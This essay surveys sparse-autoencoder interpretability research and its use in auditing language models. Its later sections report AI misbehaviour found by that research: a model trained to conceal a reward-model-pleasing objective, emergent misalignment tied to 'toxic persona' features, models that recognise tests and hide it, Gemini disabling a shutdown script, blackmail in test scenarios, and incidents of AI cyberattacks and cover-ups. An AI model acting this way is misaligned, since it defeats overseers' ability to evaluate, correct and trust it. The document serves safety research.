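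Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical despite their labels. By majority vote, three language models judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. The researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression identified the same kinds of error, though features were convenient for this, partly because Neuronpedia had already described them.

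This use does not require features from the model of interest. Smith and colleagues pointed out that a researcher could use Gemma 2 and its public dictionaries to check a dataset before training a larger model on it.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, raised a different objection in a discussion of the DeepMind results. He expected that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better, so he thought the experiment was better evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about sparse autoencoders. He thought most of the value of interpretability lay in cases where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. For example, a classifier that should recognise a person's profession from a biography may have learned to rely on gender. A researcher can find the features related to gender and delete them without collecting examples labelled by gender.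 Marks acknowledged that removing gendered words had also worked well on this task, which made the demonstration less impressive. A DeepMind researcher replied that harmful intent is a concept people need to detect, so a large gap between features and probes still counts against the features.

I find the objection about discovery persuasive as a description of what features are for, but judging features by discovery makes them harder to evaluate, because nobody can count the discoveries a method missed.

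### Feature absorption

Some of the faults that DeepMind cited come from the training objective. The best understood is *feature absorption*. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by David Chanin and colleagues, describes it with the first letters of words, which are a convenient test because a program can check them for every word.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "snake" by a direction n, each of length one and at right angles to the other. The activation for "snake" is then s + n, because the word has both properties. Two dictionaries can describe this:

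| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Direction s, fires on every S word | Direction s, fires on every S word except "snake" |
| Feature 2 | Direction n, fires on "snake" | Direction s + n, fires on "snake" |
| Features active on "snake" | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, but the one on the right uses fewer active features. Training rewards sparsity, so it favors that dictionary, even though its "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on some words that start with S. The same can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Someone who reads the feature's strongest examples sees only words that start with S and has no reason to suspect that it misses any.

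To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues used probes to find the features that best identify each starting letter, then looked for words that begin with that letter but don't activate those features. Among the Gemma Scope dictionaries, wider and sparser ones showed more absorption. This is a problem for scaling, because the larger dictionaries that reveal rare concepts also miss more instances of common ones. Absorption may also be one reason why Anthropic's brain-science feature in Sonnet missed so many relevant passages, though a shortage of suitable features could produce the same pattern.

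### Matryoshka autoencoders and SAEBench

A proposed repair takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. The smallest contains the first m₁ features, the next contains the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each has to rebuild the activation without help from the later features:

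x̂ₘ = b + Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² for all the sizes m.

In the snake example, suppose the small dictionary contains only feature 1 and the full one contains both. The small dictionary reconstructs s but not n with separate features, a squared error of 1, and neither with the absorbed feature, a squared error of 2. The full dictionary has no error either way. If the penalty is λ per active feature, the total loss on "snake" is 1 + 2λ with separate features and 2 + λ with the absorbed one. Separate features therefore give a lower loss whenever λ is below 1, whereas the ordinary loss is always lower with the absorbed feature.

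Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared this design with six others in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and scored each on eight measures, including reconstruction, automated interpretability, absorption and single-feature probing. Another measure tests whether features can change one fact without disturbing related ones. For example, a test might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

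Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures, and their lead grew with dictionary size. They were slightly worse at reconstruction, so comparing designs only by error and sparsity, as most earlier work had, would have ranked them too low. Methods without autoencoders still beat every design on several tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues had also tried eight designs as probes and found that newer ones did only slightly better than older ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

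*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the benchmarks themselves, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders with random baselines.

### Readable features in untrained models

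Bricken and colleagues could use automated interpretability scores to distinguish the features of a trained one-layer transformer from those of one with shuffled weights, once they excluded single-token features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

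The University of Bristol researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the normal models, versions with random weights, and a control version that received random noise in place of each token's usual vector. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features, and the researchers scored the descriptions with fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the right tokens are marked.

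The control scored near chance. Features from the random models scored much closer to those from the trained models, and in the 6.9B model the scores overlapped. The gap was wider in Pythia-70M, the smallest model, so testing only that model might have suggested that the score separates real features from spurious ones fairly well.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can recover that. So a high average score cannot establish that the model learned the features, though the result does not show that features of trained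 models are meaningless.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), from EleutherAI, compared two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features had a match. Mismatches also appeared across three language models. Autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty agreed more often than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. TopK had reduced shrinkage and dead features, but it apparently made the learned features less consistent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

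Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They found that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. To check whether the features in larger ones are basic units, they trained a second autoencoder on those features' directions. Many features turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, much as a feature for a particular physicist might combine science, a nationality and fame. A larger dictionary therefore isn't just a more precise version of a smaller one. They suggested choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

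In late 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues) compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with ones trained on 500 million. With 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million run, and automated interpretability scores sometimes rose with less data. Individual features needed more data to stabilize. In one type of autoencoder for Gemma, the share that closely matched a feature from the 500-million run rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 29% at 50 million.

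Gemma Scope used billions of tokens per dictionary, but an outside researcher on a limited budget who only needs good reconstructions from a small dictionary could apparently use far fewer. A researcher who wants to make claims about a particular feature needs more data and should check that the feature reappears.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a check that takes less compute. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M from three random starting points. They counted a feature as stable if both other runs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and 3% when 256 were active. All the runs saw the data in the same order, which probably made matches easier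 to find.

A classifier using six simple statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would be stable. It reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for how often the feature fires. The most useful statistic was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. To the researchers' surprise, features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. The classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-410M, which suggests that small models can help researchers decide which features to trust in somewhat larger ones. It needed adjusting for GPT-2 small, so it might not carry over to a frontier model without similar work.

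### Open models and the missing frontier tests

The main experiments in these papers used open-weight language models with at most 9 billion parameters, and none of the papers reports tests on a frontier model. Universities, EleutherAI and independent researchers did most of the work. Google DeepMind was the main exception, and it also used an open-weight model.

Frontier laboratories found some of these faults themselves and could have found the others. Bricken and colleagues ran the shuffled-weights control, and Anthropic reported the poor sensitivity of Sonnet's features. But several of the tests are much easier on small open models. Measuring agreement between training runs means training the same dictionary repeatedly, which would have been very expensive for one with 34 million features. Lim and colleagues could train nine dictionaries on Pythia-70M for their main comparison alone.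 Heap and colleagues needed a family of models of different sizes whose weights they could replace with random numbers. Without open models, these faults would probably have come to light later, with fewer repetitions and less outside checking. Outsiders could not, for example, test Anthropic's favourable probing result on the original data.

It is less clear whether these results would hold on a frontier model. Absorption follows from rewarding sparsity, so it should also occur in larger models, and larger dictionaries make it worse. The comparisons with probes and prompting are harder to extrapolate. A stronger model might represent harmful intent as a single clear concept that a good dictionary could find, but linear probes might also work better on that model.

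Running AxBench on such a model would be inexpensive. At the reported price, the labelled training examples for 500 concepts cost less than $5 per layer. But a researcher would also need the model's activations and a dictionary trained on them, and for closed models, usually only people at the company that owns the model have access to these.

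## 2025–2026: Features used to examine production models

Anthropic and OpenAI can access the activations of their closed models, and from 2025 they used features to investigate how those models behave. Some of this work traced how a model reaches an answer. The rest looked for bad behaviour or its causes, often without labelled examples to train a probe on, the situation in which Marks had expected features to be most useful.

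### Circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder finds concepts in the activations at one layer, but it doesn't show how a model gets from one concept to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to follow those steps through a whole model. The researchers developed it on an 18-layer research model and then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

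The first step is to train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D(k→ℓ) · a(k)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature values, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. E(ℓ) holds the encoder weights, and D(k→ℓ) the decoder weights from features at layer k to the output at layer ℓ. Training minimises

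L = Σ_ℓ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The vector dᵢ concatenates all the decoder weights of feature i, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about λ to the loss whatever its exact value, so this penalty should cause less shrinkage than L1.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. It left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained, with 235 features active per token. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features and left 11.5% unexplained, with 88 active per token. This fits OpenAI's finding that stronger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

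The second step is to build a *replacement model*, in which the transcoder replaces every MLP block. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers also make a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and freeze the attention patterns (which earlier tokens each token draws on) and the normalisation factors. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the errors have been added back, so the match is not evidence that the features work the way the model does.

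The third step is the *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the likely output tokens. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the value of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the sum of the weights along every direct route to the target. The contributions add up to the target's value before its threshold is applied. In a made-up example, a Texas feature with value 2 and a weight of 1.5 into a "say Austin" feature contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. If everything else contributes 1, the Texas feature supplies three-quarters of the total.

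A short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They group similar features by hand, then test the graph by suppressing a group in the original model.

### One prompt, and the share that the method explained

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Templeton and colleagues had used a similar prompt about Kobe Bryant on Sonnet, but they could only rank the features by importance. The graph for Haiku also shows how the features connect. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Dallas also connects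 directly to "Austin", so Haiku used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step, because a model that had memorised the sentence would not be expected to change its answer in that way.

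The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Frozen attention is one reason for the failures. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why attention went to that word, which is the interesting part. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

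Ameisen and colleagues also compared the effects of changing features in the local replacement model with the effects of the same changes in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew with each layer, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse, so more compute alone won't fix this.

Researchers later ran the same method on a weak and a stronger model, a comparison Templeton and colleagues had lacked. For the sum 36 + 59, both models had features for the final digit and for the approximate size of the answer, though these patterns were clearer in Haiku, the stronger model. Features that work the same way across languages were also more common in Haiku than in a smaller model. Haiku's transcoder could be larger, however, so the difference may not come entirely from the model.

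### Circuit tracing outside Anthropic

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to a GPT-2 Small task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and the model should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

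Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. The replacement model predicted 59% of tokens correctly, in line with Anthropic's results. Goodfire used the attribution graph to find features that respond to larger numbers in a sequence, including a date in Roman numerals, but several of them behaved differently from Hanna's neurons. The strongest one promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire picked the features using only the 1711 prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

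This check only works on a model that people already partly understand, and such models are small. Nobody has an independent account of how Haiku works to compare with its graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours. At $2 per hour, these would cost roughly $400 and $7,700. An open library, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays graphs for any model that has trained transcoders, and lets users change features to test them. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced tools for circuit tracing with attention. Outside researchers can't apply the method to Haiku because they don't have its weights.

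### A model trained to hide its objective

In March 2025, Marks and other Anthropic researchers described an *auditing game*, a test of whether investigators can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal. They trained a model on text that included fictional documents about a study of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed quirks that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to act on some of these quirks and penalised it for mentioning them.

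The model also began to act on reward-model quirks that it had only seen described in text. When it wrote a poem, for example, it often added a verse about the poem itself. It had learned a general strategy of writing responses that reward models would score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using autoencoder features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send prompts and failed to find it. The result supports the argument that a paid interface is not enough to investigate a model, but it doesn't show how much the features helped, since the successful teams could also search the training data.

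Lindsey and colleagues later trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model. In ordinary text, one feature fired almost only on passages about the fictional study. In conversations, it fired on all 100 short test prompts, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversation format, it fired on only one, a request for a poem.

| Behaviour | Before suppressing the features for reward-model quirks | After |
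|---|---|---|
| Starting the extra verse after a poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call the emergency number | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

When the model suggested adding chocolate to a soup, features for recipes in general contributed most to the suggestion. Training had apparently taught the model this habit directly, in addition to the general strategy. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, so these experiments explain the hidden objective but don't show that features would have revealed it.

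The auditing game doesn't require a production model, because researchers can train an objective into any model able to learn it. In December 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers released a replica built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model for which Goodfire had already published an autoencoder.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*. As outside researchers, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let them change the model but not inspect its internals.

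Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, investigated the cause at OpenAI. They produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples for each. They then trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared the model before and after the bad training:

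1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 prompts that tend to elicit malicious answers, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these features and picked out those that made it most misaligned while leaving at most 10% of its answers incoherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether the behaviour went away.

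This left ten features. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted persona. Several others respond to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned such characters from its original training text, and the bad examples strengthened them because a bad character gives bad advice. The strengthened character then also affects answers on other subjects.

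The change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the behavioural test detected no misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored zero for misalignment on the same test.

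Wang and colleagues wrote that autoencoders had helped them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions. They also wrote that the case was easy because they already knew the bad behaviour, they could measure it automatically, and the extra training was short. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most and found several that re-aligned the model when increased.

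### The same features in models a person can download

Arditi and Chen were already looking for these features in two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They did the work in May 2025 in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with an Anthropic researcher as mentor, and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's project. They described it in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) and released their autoencoders.

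In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn used these and the Gemma Scope suites on four models. They trained each model on bad medical, legal or security advice, and trained another copy on good advice in the same field to cancel out changes due to the subject alone. They then read the descriptions of the features that differed most, chose about 30 per model, and steered with each.

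As a control, they steered with 50 random features from the same group of strongly changed ones. The table gives the share of misaligned answers at each feature's best steering strength, with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

| Model | After bad training | Chosen features, average | Random features, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 2.2% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
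| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 4.6% | 0.06% |

The averages for the chosen features are low because only about a fifth of them worked. The best was a feature for "evil" jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, which closely resembles OpenAI's. It made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad training. The strongest effect was in the largest model, but this could be a coincidence, since there was only one model of that size and its dictionary was twice as large.

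Reducing a feature also lowered the misalignment rate in some misaligned models, and one Gemma 2 feature brought it close to 1%. But the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it. How much a feature changed during bad training also didn't predict how well it steered the model, so ranking features by change is useful only for choosing candidates.

Vetter and colleagues cite several groups that found similar misalignment directions without an autoencoder. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied one such direction in Qwen2.5. When they added it to a model that shared only its original training with the source model, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a model's own direction roughly halved its misalignment rate of 21%. The transplant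 effect is small, and the misalignment left after removal suggests that one direction is not the whole mechanism.

The general finding that bad training strengthens existing persona features holds in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. But OpenAI had to study GPT-4o itself to learn which features it has and how early they give a warning.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test is poor evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes experiments on this problem. Anthropic compared Sonnet's internal representations during training, then suppressed those linked to evaluation awareness, both in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer automated audits.

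The AI news publication Transformer reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger over training. They were active when Sonnet read invented emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. With these features suppressed, Sonnet mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

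The natural interpretation is that some of Sonnet's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But a feature for AI safety may also represent how a well-behaved model acts, so suppressing it could weaken good behaviour directly. Suppressing a feature that represents only that a scenario is artificial would give a clearer result, if the dictionary has one.

Outsiders could run the same experiment on any open-weight model that can detect when it is being tested, and several such models have suitable dictionaries, but the results would not show whether Sonnet 4.5's safety scores were inflated.

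Examining a model only through its outputs became less adequate with Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model was less likely than Opus 4.5 to mention being tested. Anthropic added that Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. A customer reading the answers might have taken the lower rate as an improvement.

### Features in later system cards

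Another Anthropic system card describes isolated cases in which a model left out concerning information, and lists feature monitoring among the follow-up investigations. In its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used autoencoder features, attribution graphs and *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about activations). To find the relevant features, its researchers compared prompts that differed in the behaviour of interest.

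Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. *Section 4b*, from a set of outside notes on the model's system card, describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and used features to check them for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, places the autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic trained it on a snapshot from the later stages of training, whereas it had trained the 2024 Sonnet dictionaries on ordinary text. Researchers used gradients to find features that affected the output, including some labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

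Feature labels can mislead. In May 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. For example, two features in Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent the colour green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect, because that feature was about colour codes in programming.

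Claude Opus 4.7 had to identify the effective feature in each of ten groups. The score runs from 0, for always ranking that feature first, to 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

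With the usual information, Opus did barely better than chance. The researchers had deliberately chosen lookalike features and had only ten groups, but an auditor would also find lookalikes in a large dictionary. The researchers had the same problem with several "desperation" features in Haiku 4.5. Only one, when increased, made the model resort to blackmail in a test that it normally recognises and refuses. Its connections led to features about acting on desperation, while the others' led to features about discussing it.

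### Autoencoders for whole turns

Long transcripts are also hard to examine because they produce so many activations. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 activations, most of them about grammar or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic described work by researchers in its fellowship programme on *turn-averaged* autoencoders, which are trained on the residual stream averaged over each user or assistant turn. The same answer would then have 100 active features in total.

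The fellows trained a turn-averaged autoencoder and an ordinary one on the middle layer of the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, using a million public conversations. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged one had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles.

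Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to identify which of ten turns a set of features came from. It was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often correspond to specific words. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. An auditor might use turn-averaged features to find a suspicious turn and ordinary features to examine it.

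Anthropic chose an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters for this work, although it has access to its own models. The problem came from auditing production models, but the fellows could develop a solution without using one.

### What a released model's weights would have allowed

If outsiders had been able to download these production models on the day of release, they could have done some of the work above, but some of it relied on things a release doesn't include.

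| Question | Needed besides the released model |
|---|---|
| How does Haiku 3.5 find a state's capital? | A transcoder and the compute to train it |
| Which features spread misalignment in GPT-4o? | An autoencoder and some bad training data |
| Does suppressing test-related features change Sonnet 4.5's behaviour? | An autoencoder and test scenarios |
| Did those features grow while Sonnet 4.5 trained? | Snapshots from training |
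| Did Mythos Preview show signs of cheating during training? | Transcripts from training |

Access to the model's internals and a moderate budget would have been enough for the first three. The last two need records that only the developer has, and even open-weight developers rarely publish them.

Vetter and colleagues faced a similar limit with open models. They wanted to find the training text that had taught the models their bad characters, but the developers had not disclosed it. They searched a million documents from a public collection instead and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. OpenAI had trained its GPT-4o autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's own training data, and could in principle run the same search on the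 original text.

Anthropic could examine Sonnet 4.5 before release and Mythos Preview during training, while it could still change the models. Third-party evaluators could do the same if the access Anthropic has promised them starts before release and covers snapshots and training transcripts.

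## December 2025–December 2026: New priorities, other methods and a return to neurons

In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best tool for suppressing the model's awareness of tests was a steering vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Sonnet had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate was about 8% with the vector subtracted from its activations. The work had also looked like a success for features, a much more complex tool, since ones linked to suspicious content and AI safety had grown stronger during training. The Google DeepMind team wrote that a year earlier it would certainly have expected sparse autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier.

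### Google DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering

The team behind Gemma Scope had been trying to reverse-engineer language models completely. The post explains why the team now treats that as one bet among several. Its new approach starts from a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a safety problem on future ones. Researchers then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning.

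The team blamed much of its slow progress in 2024 on how it had measured sparse autoencoders. It had compared them by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but nobody could say how much it mattered to reduce an error that remained substantial. The team saw scaling to frontier models as a basic test, which the method had passed. The team had learned far more from concrete tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where a linear probe had outperformed the autoencoders' features.

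The new programme still uses sparse autoencoders for discovery. The team's rule is that researchers who know what they want to study should build a dataset for it, while those who don't can use features to find hypotheses. For example, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were studying hallucinations when they found features that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers or decline simple questions. The search that found the features did not involve refusals, so their effect on refusals was a real test of what they meant. The team also mentions a result that goes against its rule, in which Nguyen and colleagues found that features made better detectors of personal information, though not on English-only text.

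One reader objected in the comments that the most important breakthroughs come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team admitted that its members disagreed about how much undirected research to support, but thought the field already had more than enough of it.

The team attributed part of the success of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic to being among the first to look inside new frontier models and to having training transcripts that outsiders can't see. It did not recommend working on toy models or GPT-2 Small, because their quirks may not carry over, and it noted that evaluation awareness had hardly appeared in any model before 2025. Outside researchers can now, however, train this behaviour into an open-weight model on purpose, and simple methods need less compute.

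One of the team's own investigations, which did not use model internals, examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. Methods that use activations were resource-intensive to apply to such a model, so the researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it could not reconcile two instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini complied every time.

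### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old agenda as fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how those components interact. The Sonnet dictionaries and the attribution graphs were both part of that agenda. Lindsey wrote on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new work that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

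One of Lindsey's reasons weakens part of Google DeepMind's advice. In 2025, reading Gemini's written reasoning had been enough to explain its behaviour. By late 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, researchers will need activations to answer questions they could once answer by reading a transcript, and only the company that owns a closed model has its activations.

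Lindsey also pointed to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and outsiders can't find that out by studying a substitute model.

Both teams continued to work with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after its post, and Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Newer methods now compete with sparse autoencoders, including two that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

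### Descriptions of activations in words

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only as a combination of features from a fixed list, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary text. One model, the *verbalizer* V, reads an activation h and writes a description z. A second model, the *reconstructor* R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

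L = average over h of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description that V writes for h

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study and receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the same model's layers up to the one that supplies the activations. Training proceeds in two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone explains 30–40% of the variance.
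2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that the reconstructor turns into a closer match. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

The finished autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance, roughly the same as the Sonnet dictionaries, which explained at least 65%. Summaries of the input already provided about half of that, so a good score doesn't mean that the text reveals anything beyond what the model has just read. The first stage and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keep the descriptions readable, which the loss doesn't require.

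Anthropic developed the method on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In one test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet. The line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Opus with the difference between the outputs. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the steering worked only about half the time.

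The method was more useful when nobody knew the answer in advance. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

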